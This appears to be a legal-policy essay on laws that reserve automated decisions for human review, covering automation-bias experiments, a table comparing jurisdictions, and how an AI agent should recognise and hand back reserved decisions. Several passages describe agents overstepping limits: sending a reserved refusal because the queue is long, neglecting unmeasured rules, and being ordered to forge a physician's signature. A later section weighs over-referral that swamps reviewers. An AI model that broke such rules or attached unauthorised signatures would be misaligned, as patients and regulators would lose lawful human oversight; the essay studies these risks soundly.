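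In contrast, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which risk scores did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the scores or a language model would have made the decisions less accurate. This can be reconciled with the finding about 90% of judges because the two studies involve different algorithms and address different questions. A judge can be better than an algorithm overall and still be wrong to override it in most of the cases where she does.

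### How a careful reviewer can lower accuracy

Suppose a program decides 100 cases, each with two possible outcomes, and gets 90 right. A reviewer checks them all and overturns 12, four of which the program had got wrong.

| | Program was right | Program was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer leaves the decision | 82 | 6 | 88 |
| Reviewer overturns it | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

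The final decision is right in the 82 cases she correctly left alone and the four she corrected, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. Her manager might still think well of her, because she caught 40% of the errors and wrongly overturned fewer than one in ten of the correct decisions. But there were nine times as many correct decisions as errors, so she introduced eight new errors while fixing four. With two possible outcomes, review improves accuracy only if more than half of the decisions a reviewer overturns were wrong, and only a third of hers were.

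The same reviewer would improve the results of a less accurate program. If the program got 70 of 100 cases right, and she corrected wrong decisions and spoiled right ones at the same rates as before, she would correct 12 and spoil about six, raising accuracy to about 76%. With a program that got 97 right, she would correct about one and spoil nearly nine, lowering accuracy to about 90%. A reviewer who improved accuracy when an employer bought its software may therefore reduce accuracy after an upgrade, unless she learns to overturn fewer decisions.

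Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the 100 cases are all proposed refusals of medical care, the only kind of decision that California's rule requires a clinician to make. The reviewer reduces the number of wrongful refusals from ten to six but approves unnecessary treatment for eight patients. Accuracy falls, but the review is worthwhile if refusing necessary care is more than twice as bad as paying for unnecessary care, as most legislators would probably say it is.

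### Purposes other than accuracy

Defenders of these laws can also reply that legislators wanted human decisions for reasons besides accuracy, including respect for the person and having somebody to hold responsible. Green accepts part of this argument. Like Huq, he does not support a general right to a human decision but would leave ethical judgments to people. He also cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

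Experiments are badly suited to testing this kind of judgment because they usually score decisions against a right answer. There is a right answer, at least in principle, when someone reads a mammogram, but not when someone decides whether it would be "fair and reasonable" to waive Joseph Pintarich's interest. An accuracy score therefore couldn't settle whether an official or a program should make that decision.

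Experiments can also remove a person's main advantage, which is access to information that the software lacks. A real loan officer can phone an applicant and ask about a gap in her employment. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their programs the same facts as the participants, who said afterwards that they saw their value in assessing an applicant's particular situation. This objection has some force, but it does not account for the bail study, in which judges decided real cases and most still did badly when they overrode the algorithm.

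The reply also does not justify token review. A doctor who signs a refusal in a second or so, as ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna did, is not showing the patient respect or exercising judgment on her behalf. Human review serves purposes beyond accuracy only if the reviewer pays attention, and the experiments suggest that assigning someone to review decisions does not ensure that they will.

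### Which requirements have evidence behind them

Nearly every legal test of human involvement requires *authority to overrule* the software. A review can't change anything without that authority, but the bail study shows that having it does not make decisions better. Judges plainly feel free to use it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk scores and found that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

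The evidence for *training* is weak. The Pakistani physicians' 20 hours did not protect them from planted errors, and a warning about discrimination did not make the professionals in the Commission's experiment follow the generic program less. This is a problem for the EU's AI Act, which mentions automation bias by name, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. An employer could satisfy a checklist by recording that it had told its reviewers about the bias. A more demanding alternative, described in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), would reveal much more than a training certificate. Reviewers monitor a system for a set period, and researchers count the bad outputs they catch.

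Reviewers might improve if they learned how their decisions turned out. Participants in the Commission's experiment complained that they got no such feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to what people could learn.

The evidence is better for requiring enough time, as Colorado's rules in effect do, though nobody has established how much is enough. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessed tissue samples with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice in about 7% of 560 assessments. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it did seem to make the resulting errors larger. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) about working with AI agents said that under time pressure they focused on finishing the task rather than understanding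 how the agent had produced its output.

Too little time can weaken human review even without AI. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court may check the papers and enter a default judgment for the other side. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each debt collection case. Law students who audited 188 of these judgments took 14 minutes per case and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether. In another experiment in the same study, 66 law students received recommendations from a language model, with links to the relevant passages in the court file. They were 6% more accurate and 26% faster than students without this help, though they had more time than court staff do.

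That result supports giving reviewers the original documents, which Colorado's definition of human review comes close to requiring. It also suggests that Colorado's ban on AI assistance in reviews may have a drawback. But sources can also mislead. When the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study thought that a cited source supported a wrong answer, they kept their correct answer in only eight of 23 cases. When they saw no such support, they kept it in 23 of 25. The samples are small, but the difference is very large. A link helps if the reviewer uses it to check a specific fact, but it may do harm if she assumes from it that somebody has already checked.

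Evidence is mixed on whether explanations of the software's output help reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024. Their 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI when its output came with explanations, but this does not show that they got better at catching its mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who checked facts relied too much on an AI's verdict when they saw it with its evidence and reasoning. Showing them two opposing verdicts seemed to reduce this overreliance.

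Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising. The 2026 analysis found better results when each handled different parts of a task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's answers did better when the model was right but no better when it was wrong. That imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. An insurer could, for example, ask its physician whether the file contains any record of physiotherapy before showing her the draft refusal.

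Few of these laws specify whether the reviewer sees the recommendation before forming her own view, although the order affects how independent her decision is. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after forming their own view of a case. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they saw it second and 75% without AI. The AI alone scored 87%. The order made no significant difference overall, but the AI-first group did better on final diagnoses and next steps.

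*First Impressions* (2026), a study of shopping decisions, also found that AI summaries of customer reviews had the most influence when people saw them first. Early advice seems to carry more weight, which improves accuracy if the advice is good. A manager who writes down his own assessment before seeing the AI's advice therefore creates good evidence that he made the decision, but does not necessarily make a better one. He also has reason to keep his notes away from the software, because when doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial entered their own answers first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis appeared to shift towards those answers.

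None of these experiments varied whether reviewers had to *give reasons* or *answer for the result*. Everett and colleagues asked every doctor for evidence for and against each diagnosis, so their trial cannot show whether writing it down helped. The closest evidence on answering for the result comes from Albright, who compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive algorithmic recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because a judge who follows a recommendation is less exposed to blame if the defendant reoffends. If so, naming the person responsible, as California does, could lead that person to check more carefully or to follow the software's recommendations more often.

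The largest gap in this research is human review after a decision, which the GDPR, the British Act and Colorado's law all offer. Almost all the experiments study people who receive advice and then decide. Someone who reviews a refused loan has a harder job in one respect, because she is asked to reverse a decision her employer has already made. But she also has the applicant's objection and perhaps a letter that the software did not process, which ought to make an error easier to find.

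## How an agent can recognise a decision the law keeps for a human

A human reviewer can correct only the cases that reach her. When an AI agent handles a case from start to finish, someone or something has to notice when a step must be left to a human. The deployer can often build in a stop beforehand, but an agent that chooses its own steps will sometimes reach a decision the deployer did not foresee. The agent then needs a way to tell whether the law keeps that decision for a human.

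### The laws side by side

| Rule | Who must decide | When a human comes in | Outcomes covered | Machine influence that triggers the rule | What the human must do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, medical necessity | A physician or other competent licensed professional | Before | Refusals, delays and modifications of care | Software decides, even partly on medical grounds | Consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | Two state insurance regulators |
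| EU, Article 22 | Someone with real influence, unless an exception applies | Before; under an exception, usually afterwards on request | Good and bad, if the effect is significant | Software decides alone, or the decision-maker draws strongly on its score | Assess the relevant data, with authority to change the result | Data protection authorities and courts |
| Britain, Articles 22A to 22D | Software may decide, with limits for sensitive data | Afterwards, on request | Good and bad, if the effect is significant | No meaningful human involvement | Much the same as in the EU, under draft guidance | Information Commission and courts |
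| California, privacy rules | Software may decide | Opt-out before or appeal after, with exceptions | Providing or denying work, housing, credit, education or health care | No human involvement | Understand and analyse the output and other relevant information, with authority to change the result | California Privacy Protection Agency |
| Colorado | Software may decide | Afterwards, on request, if commercially reasonable | Adverse outcomes | More than a trivial factor, and it affects the outcome | Consider primary evidence and not default to the output | Attorney General |
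| Australia, discretionary powers | The official or a delegate, unless a statute lets a computer decide | Before | Good and bad | No official reached a conclusion | Reach a conclusion on the case | Courts and review bodies |
| Germany, section 35a | An official, if there is discretion or a margin of judgment, or if no law permits automation | Before | Good and bad rulings | The ruling is fully automated | Not specified | Administrative courts |
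| Canada, federal directive | A human, at impact levels III and IV | Before | Those with serious effects that are hard to reverse | The system would make the final decision | Make the final decision | Treasury Board; courts only indirectly |

In every row, the duty falls on the deployer. Where the rules describe what the human must do, they require that person to examine the case, not just sign off on it.

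The laws differ most on decisions that favour the person affected. Software may approve a scan in California, but Article 22 covers approvals too, and an Australian official has to reach a conclusion before waiving interest, even though the waiver benefits the taxpayer. The laws also differ on how much software must contribute to a decision before they apply. If a trained recruiter reads each CV and all the other relevant information alongside a software ranking, her employer falls outside California's privacy rules, but in Colorado the employer still has to produce evidence that the ranking did not materially influence her.

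Despite these differences, a deployer can usually comply with all the laws by following the strictest one. But doing so everywhere would require employees to confirm thousands of approvals that nobody would ever contest. It is less work to have the agent identify which rule applies.

### Six questions before acting

An agent may take hundreds of steps on one file, and steps such as opening a document do not call for legal analysis. The agent needs to ask these questions only before a step that changes what a person gets or what the next human to handle the file will see.

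1. Is this step a decision about a person, or does it settle that decision in practice?
2. Which place's law applies, and on what date?
3. Is the outcome adverse to anyone?
4. Does the text expressly reserve the decision for a human, or forbid software to make it alone?
5. If not, does the wording imply that a human must decide?
6. Does a clause permit automation, and does this case meet its conditions?

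The name of a step doesn't reliably show whether it is a decision. A recommendation is just advice when a clinician weighs it against the records, but under the SCHUFA ruling it may be the decision if she follows it almost every time. An agent usually can't see from one file how people treat its output, but the deployer can measure this and tell the agent. Without that information, the agent should assume that a score, ranking or shortlist decides the case for the people at the bottom, because nobody is likely to reopen their files.

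The applicable law can depend on where the person lives, where the job or service is, and what kind of organisation the deployer is. The Colorado General Assembly defined "consumer" to include job applicants who live in Colorado and anyone whom a business operating there evaluates for an opportunity in the state. A woman in Wyoming who applies for a job in Denver therefore has the same rights as an applicant who lives in Denver. California's privacy rules apply only to businesses that pass one of three thresholds, which Zweifel-Keegan lists: about $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. An applicant's file won't contain these facts about the employer.

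Which law applies usually depends on the date of the decision. Britain's new articles do not apply to decisions made before 5 February 2026, so an agent handling a complaint about an earlier decision needs the old Article 22. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that Colorado's Act covers decisions from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

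An outcome can be adverse even when it looks like a benefit. A partial approval refuses the rest of the request, and moving one applicant up a list moves another down. If nobody loses anything, the agent can often go ahead. It still has to answer the remaining questions first, because several of the laws cover favourable decisions too.

Laws that expressly require a human use a few recognisable forms of wording, with different consequences. If a decision "shall be made only by" a named profession or office, the agent must wait for that person. If the law restricts "solely automated" decisions, any competent employee can be involved, provided that she has real influence over the decision. If the law gives a right to review afterwards, as Colorado's does, the agent may carry on, but the deployer must offer the affected person a review later.

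No single word proves that a law implicitly reserves a decision for a human. "May" can give an official a choice, or just the power to do something routine. "Is satisfied that" and conditions such as "fair and reasonable" point more clearly to a person forming a view. A right to be heard before the decision is another sign, since letting someone argue her case has little point unless the decision-maker can change its mind. This sign was stronger when the only alternative to an official was a fixed program that could not consider her arguments.

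The agent should look for a permission only after it has identified the restriction that the permission must overcome. A clause that lets a computer decide under one part of an act does not cover a power in another part. General laws on electronic dealings are especially easy to misread as permission. Under section 15C of Australia's Electronic Transactions Act, a contract between automated systems is not invalid merely because no person reviewed each step, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). That rule does not let a computer exercise a tax officer's discretion.

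Sometimes a law neither reserves a decision for a human nor permits automating it. A private company may generally do what the law does not forbid, so an insurer's agent should be able to continue. A public body needs a legal basis for using its powers, and Australian drafters assume that automating a statutory decision requires express authority, so a government agency's agent should stop.

### Five tasks

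Suppose a patient belongs to a health plan that California regulates, and her records meet the plan's criteria for a scan. On the better reading, California reserves only refusals and modifications for clinicians, so the agent can approve the scan. It has to approve the one the doctor requested, though, because offering a cheaper one would be a modification.

If the records do not meet the criteria, refusing the scan is a reserved decision. The agent can recognise this because the statute contains the words "shall be made only by" and no clause that permits automation. The statute may not cover a patient whose employer pays the medical claims itself, and an agent that sees only the request cannot tell whether the patient has that kind of plan. The insurer could add the type of plan to each file, or it could have clinicians decide every refusal, which is simpler and harder to get wrong.

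Suppose an agent ranks 300 applicants for a warehouse job in Denver, and the recruiter reads only the top 30 applications. For the other 270, the ranking is in practice the decision, so the employer could not claim that the agent merely organised the applications. But Colorado's Act does not reserve this decision for a human, so the agent may rank the applicants. The employer must give notice beforehand, and afterwards give rejected applicants a disclosure and a chance of human review.

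If the agent ranks the applicants on 18 December and the employer rejects 270 of them on 5 January, the Act appears to apply, because it covers decisions made from 1 January. The employer would be wise to post the notice before the ranking. If the employer forgets, the 60-day period for correcting violations may help, though the Attorney General has to offer it only in actions he starts before 2030, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

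Article 22 of the GDPR forbids the agent to refuse a loan in Munich on its own unless an exception applies, although the person who refuses it needs no particular licence. The contract and consent exceptions depend on facts about the bank's other lending and its website, which are not in the customer's file. Unless the bank has recorded which exception it relies on and why, the agent should leave the refusal to an employee. Strictly speaking, the agent also needs an exception to approve the loan.

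The last task is *drafting a refusal to waive a tax penalty*. In this example, an Australian taxpayer filed late, and the power to waive her penalty has the same "satisfied" and "fair and reasonable" wording as the one in *Pintarich*, so a human must decide. Drafting is only preparation, so the agent can write the letter, provided an officer considers the request before the letter is sent.

However, an officer with 50 finished refusals to sign may adopt a draft just because it is there. Drafting a letter for each outcome would reduce that risk. If the office's system sends drafts automatically overnight, the agent should not write a refusal at all, because the taxpayer could receive a letter when no one has made a decision, as Pintarich did.

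### How broadly to infer a reservation

The tax example is fairly easy because its wording calls so strongly for judgment. Many older statutes only name an official, and lawyers can draw opposite conclusions about whether that means a human must decide.

On the narrow view, an official's title in a law is only weak evidence that the decision is kept for a human. Legislators wrote "the Commissioner" or "the registrar" because only people could do the work, and they never considered whether to exclude machines. If every such title excluded software, offices would have to stop calculating interest and renewing routine permits by computer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which discusses who should be responsible for what AI agents do, offers the related practical argument that agents make so many decisions in succession that having a human review each one would slow the technology "to a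 crawl".

The law sometimes prefers an automated system to unaided human judgment. Blycha and colleagues point out that aviation rules give an aircraft's collision-avoidance system priority over a contrary instruction from air traffic control. Two Australian courts expect lawyers to use software to review very large sets of documents. Where a duty depends on what is reasonably practicable, a person may have to use a tool that works better than they do, if it is available at a sensible cost.

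The broad view relies on the wording of the law. A requirement that an official "is satisfied" loses most of its meaning if a program can meet it by returning "yes", and so does a duty to consider what someone has said. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) goes further and describes a "Non-Delegable Core" of government decisions that no algorithm can legitimately make, however capable it is. These are decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or call for moral judgment in context.

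Laws that regulate the professions give the broad view some support. Blycha and colleagues note that many of these laws place duties on a registered natural person and let a firm provide the service only through that person. An AI system that gives the same advice is neither a registered person nor a firm acting through one. They discuss amending such laws to recognise registered AI systems, each with a registered individual who answers for its work. Such an amendment would hardly be needed if the current laws already covered software.

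The historical argument supports the narrow view less than it seems to. Legislators did not choose people over machines, but they did not authorise machines either, and they wrote duties on the assumption that someone would be able to carry them out. Slowness is a good reason not to have humans review everything an agent does, but a much weaker reason not to reserve a few decisions for them, because most of an agent's steps only prepare for a decision. The idea of a non-delegable core is limited because it concerns legitimacy rather than what any statute provides. Australia's NDIS amendments expressly let a computer exercise a discretion in listed circumstances, and an agent should not override them on the basis of a theory.

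Staff time is another reason to look at the wording of each power, as with the interest law in *Pintarich*, because reading a reservation too broadly would leave officers less time for the cases that need their judgment. Suppose a tax office imposes 10,000 late-filing penalties a month by applying a formula, and 1,000 people ask it to waive theirs. If officers have 1,000 hours for this work and must confirm every penalty as well as decide every waiver, they have about five and a half minutes for each decision. If software calculates the penalties and officers decide only the waivers, they have an hour for each request.

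When the law's wording is really unclear, an agent should be readier than a court might be to treat the decision as one reserved for a human. An unnecessary referral takes a few minutes, whereas a wrongly automated decision may have no legal force, and the agent could repeat it thousands of times before anyone objects, as happened with Robodebt. After a referral, the deployer's lawyers can settle the question for all decisions of that type.

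### How well language models apply such rules

Language models can often recall a legal rule and still apply it badly. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested nine models on Chinese civil cases from the years after a new Civil Code took effect in 2021. Half the cases in their collection fell under the code and half under the laws it replaced. The models had to name the provisions that applied, given the facts and the claims. They all scored above 70% when the new code governed the case and below 25% when an older law did.

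The same models correctly identified which statute a provision came from at least 88% of the time and scored above 80% on the rules for choosing between old and new law, so a lack of knowledge does not explain their errors. Depending on the model, between 69% and 94% of those errors came from applying the new code to an old case. More reasoning did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 1% and 3% on the old-law cases at every level of reasoning effort.

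Hints about the timing of laws helped some models a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from about 14% to about 50%, though Opus reached only 10% to 15%. The scoring is strict, since a model also loses marks for citing an irrelevant provision, but the models clearly tended to apply newer law to older events. An agent handling a complaint in 2027 about a job rejection from November 2026 could easily make the same mistake with Colorado's new Act. A model trained before the Act existed could make the reverse mistake, because it would know only the 2024 law. Huang and colleagues did not test that, because the Chinese code was already several years old.

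AI agents also have difficulty with exceptions. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent turn GDPR articles into logical rules with conditions and exceptions, and four others check its work. Human annotators then examined 120 of the 400 samples that passed. The agents did well when a right depended on a short list of explicit conditions, such as the right to take one's data to another company. They did worse with absolute rights, narrow exceptions, duties someone breaks by doing nothing, and limits that depend on who is acting.

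In one sample, an outside health provider could lawfully process workers' medical data. The agents extended that permission to the employer, which wanted the workers' anxiety scores for staff planning. Their rule was coherent and would run, but it was legally wrong. German law lets insurers grant claims automatically, and an agent could make the same mistake by applying that permission to a bank. The weakness with omissions matters even more here, because Article 22 applies only if nobody with real influence took part in the decision. Each annotator examined different samples, so the study does not show how often lawyers would agree about what counts as an error.

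A model that misreads a rule still tends to give an answer. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks that require a model to apply written rules on federal tax, airline baggage, immigration and housing. The best model got 44% of the hardest tax calculations right, and the best score on hard yes-or-no questions about housing law was roughly what guessing would achieve. Models did much better on baggage fees, where one reached 91% after seeing worked examples. The researchers picked these subsets for their difficulty, and newer models have since come out, so the scores are a poor guide to how today's agents would do on ordinary cases.

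The pattern of errors may hold for longer than the scores do. Most failures were wrong answers, and comparatively few produced no usable answer. Dou and colleagues counted broken programs and unreadable replies as abstentions, so they did not measure whether a model can tell that it is unsure. Still, a deployer can't count on an agent to withhold an answer when it has misunderstood a statute.

An agent can recognise the rule and still break it. An insurer's agent, for example, might correctly identify a refusal as a decision for a clinician and send it anyway because the queue is long. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) argues that agents learn to finish the task and neglect requirements that nobody measures. It introduces a test, built partly from legal texts such as the GDPR, in which finishing the task conflicts with following the rules. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026)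 found no benchmark that systematically checks whether agents keep to legal limits in real use.

This suggests dividing the six questions between the deployer and the agent. For each type of decision, lawyers can settle the place, the date, the reservation and any permission in advance, and give the agent a dated list of the answers. The agent then has to work out what kind of step it is about to take and who might lose by it. Hints improved results in the Chinese cases, which gives some reason to expect that such a list would help. It will still misclassify some cases, such as an eyelid operation that looks cosmetic but would restore the patient's sight.

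## When and how an agent should hand a decision back

Handing a decision back means getting the file to someone with the authority to decide, early enough for that person to do it properly. An agent that recognises a reserved decision can still fail at this, for example by stopping without telling anyone or by passing the case to an employee who has no power to change the outcome.

### What each kind of rule requires

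If the law reserves a decision for a human, the agent must stop before the step that puts the decision into effect. That step may come before the letter announcing the decision. For example, if changing a request's status to "denied" causes another program to send the letter to the patient, the agent must not change the status.

If the law bars solely automated decisions, the agent has to bring in someone with real power over the outcome before the decision takes effect. For the loan in Munich, that means a credit officer who can approve it, so the bank has to tell the agent which employees have that power.

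If the law grants a human review after the decision, as Colorado's does, the agent may decide, but it then has to send the disclosure and recognise any request for review. A rejected applicant is more likely to write "There must be some mistake, can I talk to someone?" than "I request meaningful human review". The agent should treat the first message as a request for review too, and pass it on with the original documents. If it reruns the application and replies itself, the applicant may never reach a human.

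### One scan, from request to decision

Suppose a doctor in California requests a scan of a patient's lower back. The request arrives complete at 9 a.m. on a Monday and isn't marked urgent, so the insurer has until the following Monday to decide. The insurer's criteria require six weeks of physiotherapy first, and the agent finds only three weeks in the records, so it can't approve the scan. It also isn't allowed to refuse it.

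The agent can still do most of the preparation. It can confirm that the patient is covered, collect the records and mark the pages that bear on each criterion. It should hand over the case that same morning, because if it spends three days perfecting the file, the clinician has three fewer days to review it.

The file should contain the doctor's request, the full records and the criteria, with a one-page index showing where to find the evidence for and against each criterion. It should also give the deadline and explain why the agent stopped. The index needs to list anything the agent could not read, such as a handwritten note on page 14, because the clinician may otherwise assume that the index covers everything.

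The wording of the task matters too. "Is this scan medically necessary for this patient?" leaves the decision to her, while "Confirm refusal" suggests that someone has already made it. Approving should also take no more effort than refusing. If she can refuse with one click but has to write a paragraph to approve, the insurer is pushing her towards refusal.

If the agent has a recommendation, the reviewer should read the records and note a provisional answer before she opens it. As with Colorado's hiring managers, the note is evidence that she formed her own view, which matters even more when the law requires the decision to be hers. A red "criteria not met" banner at the top of the file would reveal the agent's conclusion too early.

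She turns to page 14 and reads that the patient's left foot has become weak. That can be a reason to scan without waiting for physiotherapy, so she approves the request. If the agent had been able to read the note, it should have treated the case as possibly urgent and alerted a clinician at once.

After handing over the case, the agent still has to watch the deadline. If nobody has opened the file by Wednesday, it can alert another clinician, then the medical director on Thursday. It must not send a refusal just because time is running out.

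The insurer should record who decided, which documents she opened and when, her provisional answer, the agent's recommendation, and her final decision with reasons. It should also keep the version of the criteria that applied. If she had refused the scan and a new report had arrived before the letter went out, the agent should have held the letter and returned the case to her, because she would not have considered that report.

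### When the agent is unsure

California's wording makes the scan an easy case. When the agent is unsure whether the law reserves a decision, it can compare the expected downside of going ahead with the downside of handing the decision back.

Let *p* be the chance that the decision is reserved, *W* the loss from wrongly taking a reserved decision, and *H* the loss from handing the decision back. The agent should hand the decision back when *p* × *W* is greater than *H*, that is, when *p* is greater than *H* / *W*.

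Suppose wrongly taking a reserved decision causes a loss of 500, counting the harm to the person and the work of undoing it, and handing a decision back causes a loss of 20 in staff time and waiting. The agent should hand the decision back if the chance that it is reserved is above 20 / 500, or 4%. At a 10% chance, going ahead has an expected loss of 50, which is more than 20, so the agent should hand it back. At 2%, the expected loss is 10, so the agent can go ahead.

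The rule works only if the agent estimates *p* accurately, and a model that misreads a statute may assign high confidence to a wrong answer. The deployer can check the estimates by having its lawyers examine, for example, 200 decisions for which the agent put *p* below 4%. If 14 of them were reserved, the real rate was 7%, and the agent should have handed those decisions back.

Doubt about the law also differs from doubt about one person's facts, because the same legal question comes up in every similar case. Suppose an agent sees a 3% chance that the law reserves a certain type of decision, and 1,000 such cases are coming. If the agent applies the rule to each case separately, it will go ahead, because the expected cost is 15 and sending the case to a human costs 20. But a mistake about the law would be repeated in all 1,000 cases, and the expected cost of going ahead with them all is 15,000.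 A lawyer could settle the question for 2,000. Adding the 3% chance that all 1,000 cases then have to go to humans brings the expected total to 2,600, so the agent should hold the first case and ask a lawyer.

The rule does not permit an agent to take a decision that it knows is reserved. Suppose the clinicians are so overloaded that one more referral would cause delays to other patients with an estimated harm of 600. The agent still may not refuse the scan on its own on the ground that 500 is less than 600. The 500 is an estimate of the damage from an honest mistake about the law, and accepting that damage does not give the insurer permission to break the law. Legislators accepted some delay when they reserved these refusals for clinicians, and an insurer can't override that choice with its own figures.

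The insurer also controls the cost of handing a decision back, because it hires the clinicians. If it saved on salaries by cutting staff until each referral cost 100, the threshold would rise from 4% to 20%, and its agent would make more of the doubtful decisions itself. The calculation should therefore use the cost of a referral in a properly staffed office.

### Handing back too much

With a threshold of 4%, many referrals will be unnecessary. Among decisions with a 5% chance of being reserved, about 19 out of 20 will not need a human. That is acceptable when the agent refers only a few cases, but a large number can overwhelm the staff.

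Suppose an insurer's five clinicians can together review 160 cases a day at 15 minutes each, and its agent hands them 150. A more cautious version of the agent hands them 300. If the clinicians review all 300, each case gets eight minutes, so patients whose requests needed a clinician lose almost half their review time. If the clinicians still spend 15 minutes on each case, the backlog grows by 140 cases a day, and after six working days new cases will miss the deadline.

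Reviewers may also stop reading. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could "habituate" them to confirming everything. A clinician who has just opened 20 files that plainly met the criteria is likely to skim the next one, which may belong to the patient with the weak foot.

Raising the threshold would shorten the queue, but the agent would then make more decisions unlawfully. It would be better for the agent to mark whether it is certain or unsure that the law reserves each case for a human, so that the doubtful cases can go to a separate queue. The insurer's lawyers can then settle the questions that recur there.

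### An order to use a stored signature

Suppose the queue is growing and a manager now tells the agent to refuse every request that fails the criteria and attach the stored signature of one of the insurer's physicians. He says the physician has agreed to this.

The agent should not attach her signature to a decision she has not made. Her agreement makes no difference, because she would never see the patients' files. The letter would also mislead the patient about who decided. Storing the signature is harmless in itself, and the agent may attach it once she has made the decision.

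The agent should tell the manager which step it will not take and why, and carry on with its other work. It can still approve requests that meet the criteria and prepare the rest for the clinicians. It should not pretend that the signature tool is broken or get another agent to attach the signature. It also should not approve all the disputed scans in protest, since nobody has authorised it to depart from the criteria. If the insurer has named a compliance officer for such problems, the agent should inform her.

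Whether an agent should report its deployer to a regulator is more contentious. OpenAI's 2025 document bars models from acting as enforcers of the law, including by whistleblowing. There is a good case for that limit, because an agent sees only part of a company's business and someone could trick it with forged documents, but it also means the regulator may never hear of the order.

The manager could also replace the agent with a simple script that attaches the signature. The agent can't prevent that, but the manager would then be acting after a written warning. That could matter later, since a health plan that wilfully breaks these rules commits a crime.

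### Should the agent itself follow the law?

An insurer that wants to comply can build a stop into its system. In the signature case, the insurer's own manager orders the breach, so the stop has to come from somewhere else.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that, in high-stakes settings such as government, the law should require developers to design agents that comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would be loyal to the people it works for but would itself refuse to break the law for them. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and fear that a government staffed by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

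Older proposals had programmers translate a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read statutes directly. They expect future agents to keep up with changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. They would also impose legal duties on the agents themselves, which they admit would be a significant change.

The opposing view is that the deployer is responsible for compliance and the agent should do what it was designed to do. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes AI agents as "fundamentally software" and argues against applying the law of human agents to them directly, using it instead as a list of harms to design against. Other scholars would make developers, deployers or users liable for what their agents do, much as employers are liable for what their employees do.

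There are good reasons for this. The insurer has the lawyers and the facts about each patient's plan, and it can pay a penalty. An agent that acts on its own reading of the law may also block lawful work. For example, a sentence in California's law reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians. An agent that took it literally would stop approving scans, and every patient would have to wait for a clinician. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent, which are hard to apply to an AI system.

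O'Keefe and colleagues consider law-following design a complement to liability, especially where liability is weak. In government, for instance, immunity often protects officials and the state from liability for unlawful acts. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that an agent's conduct will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever the agent's legal status.

They also argue, as quoted in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), that agency law developed on the assumption that human agents have their own duty to obey the law. That assumption helped keep employers from profiting by pushing harm onto others. Without an AI agent, the manager would have needed employees to attach hundreds of signatures, and some of them would probably have objected, whereas an agent that follows every order would not.

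O'Keefe first set out the idea informally in 2022. In the discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, a critic objected that an AI that follows human preferences will comply with any obviously good law anyway. But whether it complies depends on whose preferences it follows. The manager giving the instructions wants the refusals sent, though the patients would object.

The two sides disagree less about reserved decisions than about law in general. An agent can tell without subtle interpretation that a stored signature does not satisfy "made only by" a clinician, so it should refuse to use one even if its deployer insists. Where the law is doubtful, the deployer's lawyers are better placed to decide, so the agent should follow their list and hand back any decision the list does not settle. This duty is much narrower than the one O'Keefe and colleagues propose, but today's models are more likely to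 meet it.

### What developers have published

The leading developers already ask their models to respect the law. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts the ban on violating laws among the rules that no developer or user can override. If the insurer's agent ran on an OpenAI model, it should therefore not follow the manager's order. The ban should apply even though the statute binds the health plan and not the model. Most laws about business bind companies, so a ban that covered only the model's own violations would mean very little for an agent that works for a company.

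The same version requires an agent and its user to agree on a "scope of autonomy" that covers what the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must pause for approval. If the agent can't finish a task within that scope, it has to say so and ask. Any agents it delegates to must keep to the same limits. An insurer could use this scope to make its agent pause before any refusal or partial approval.

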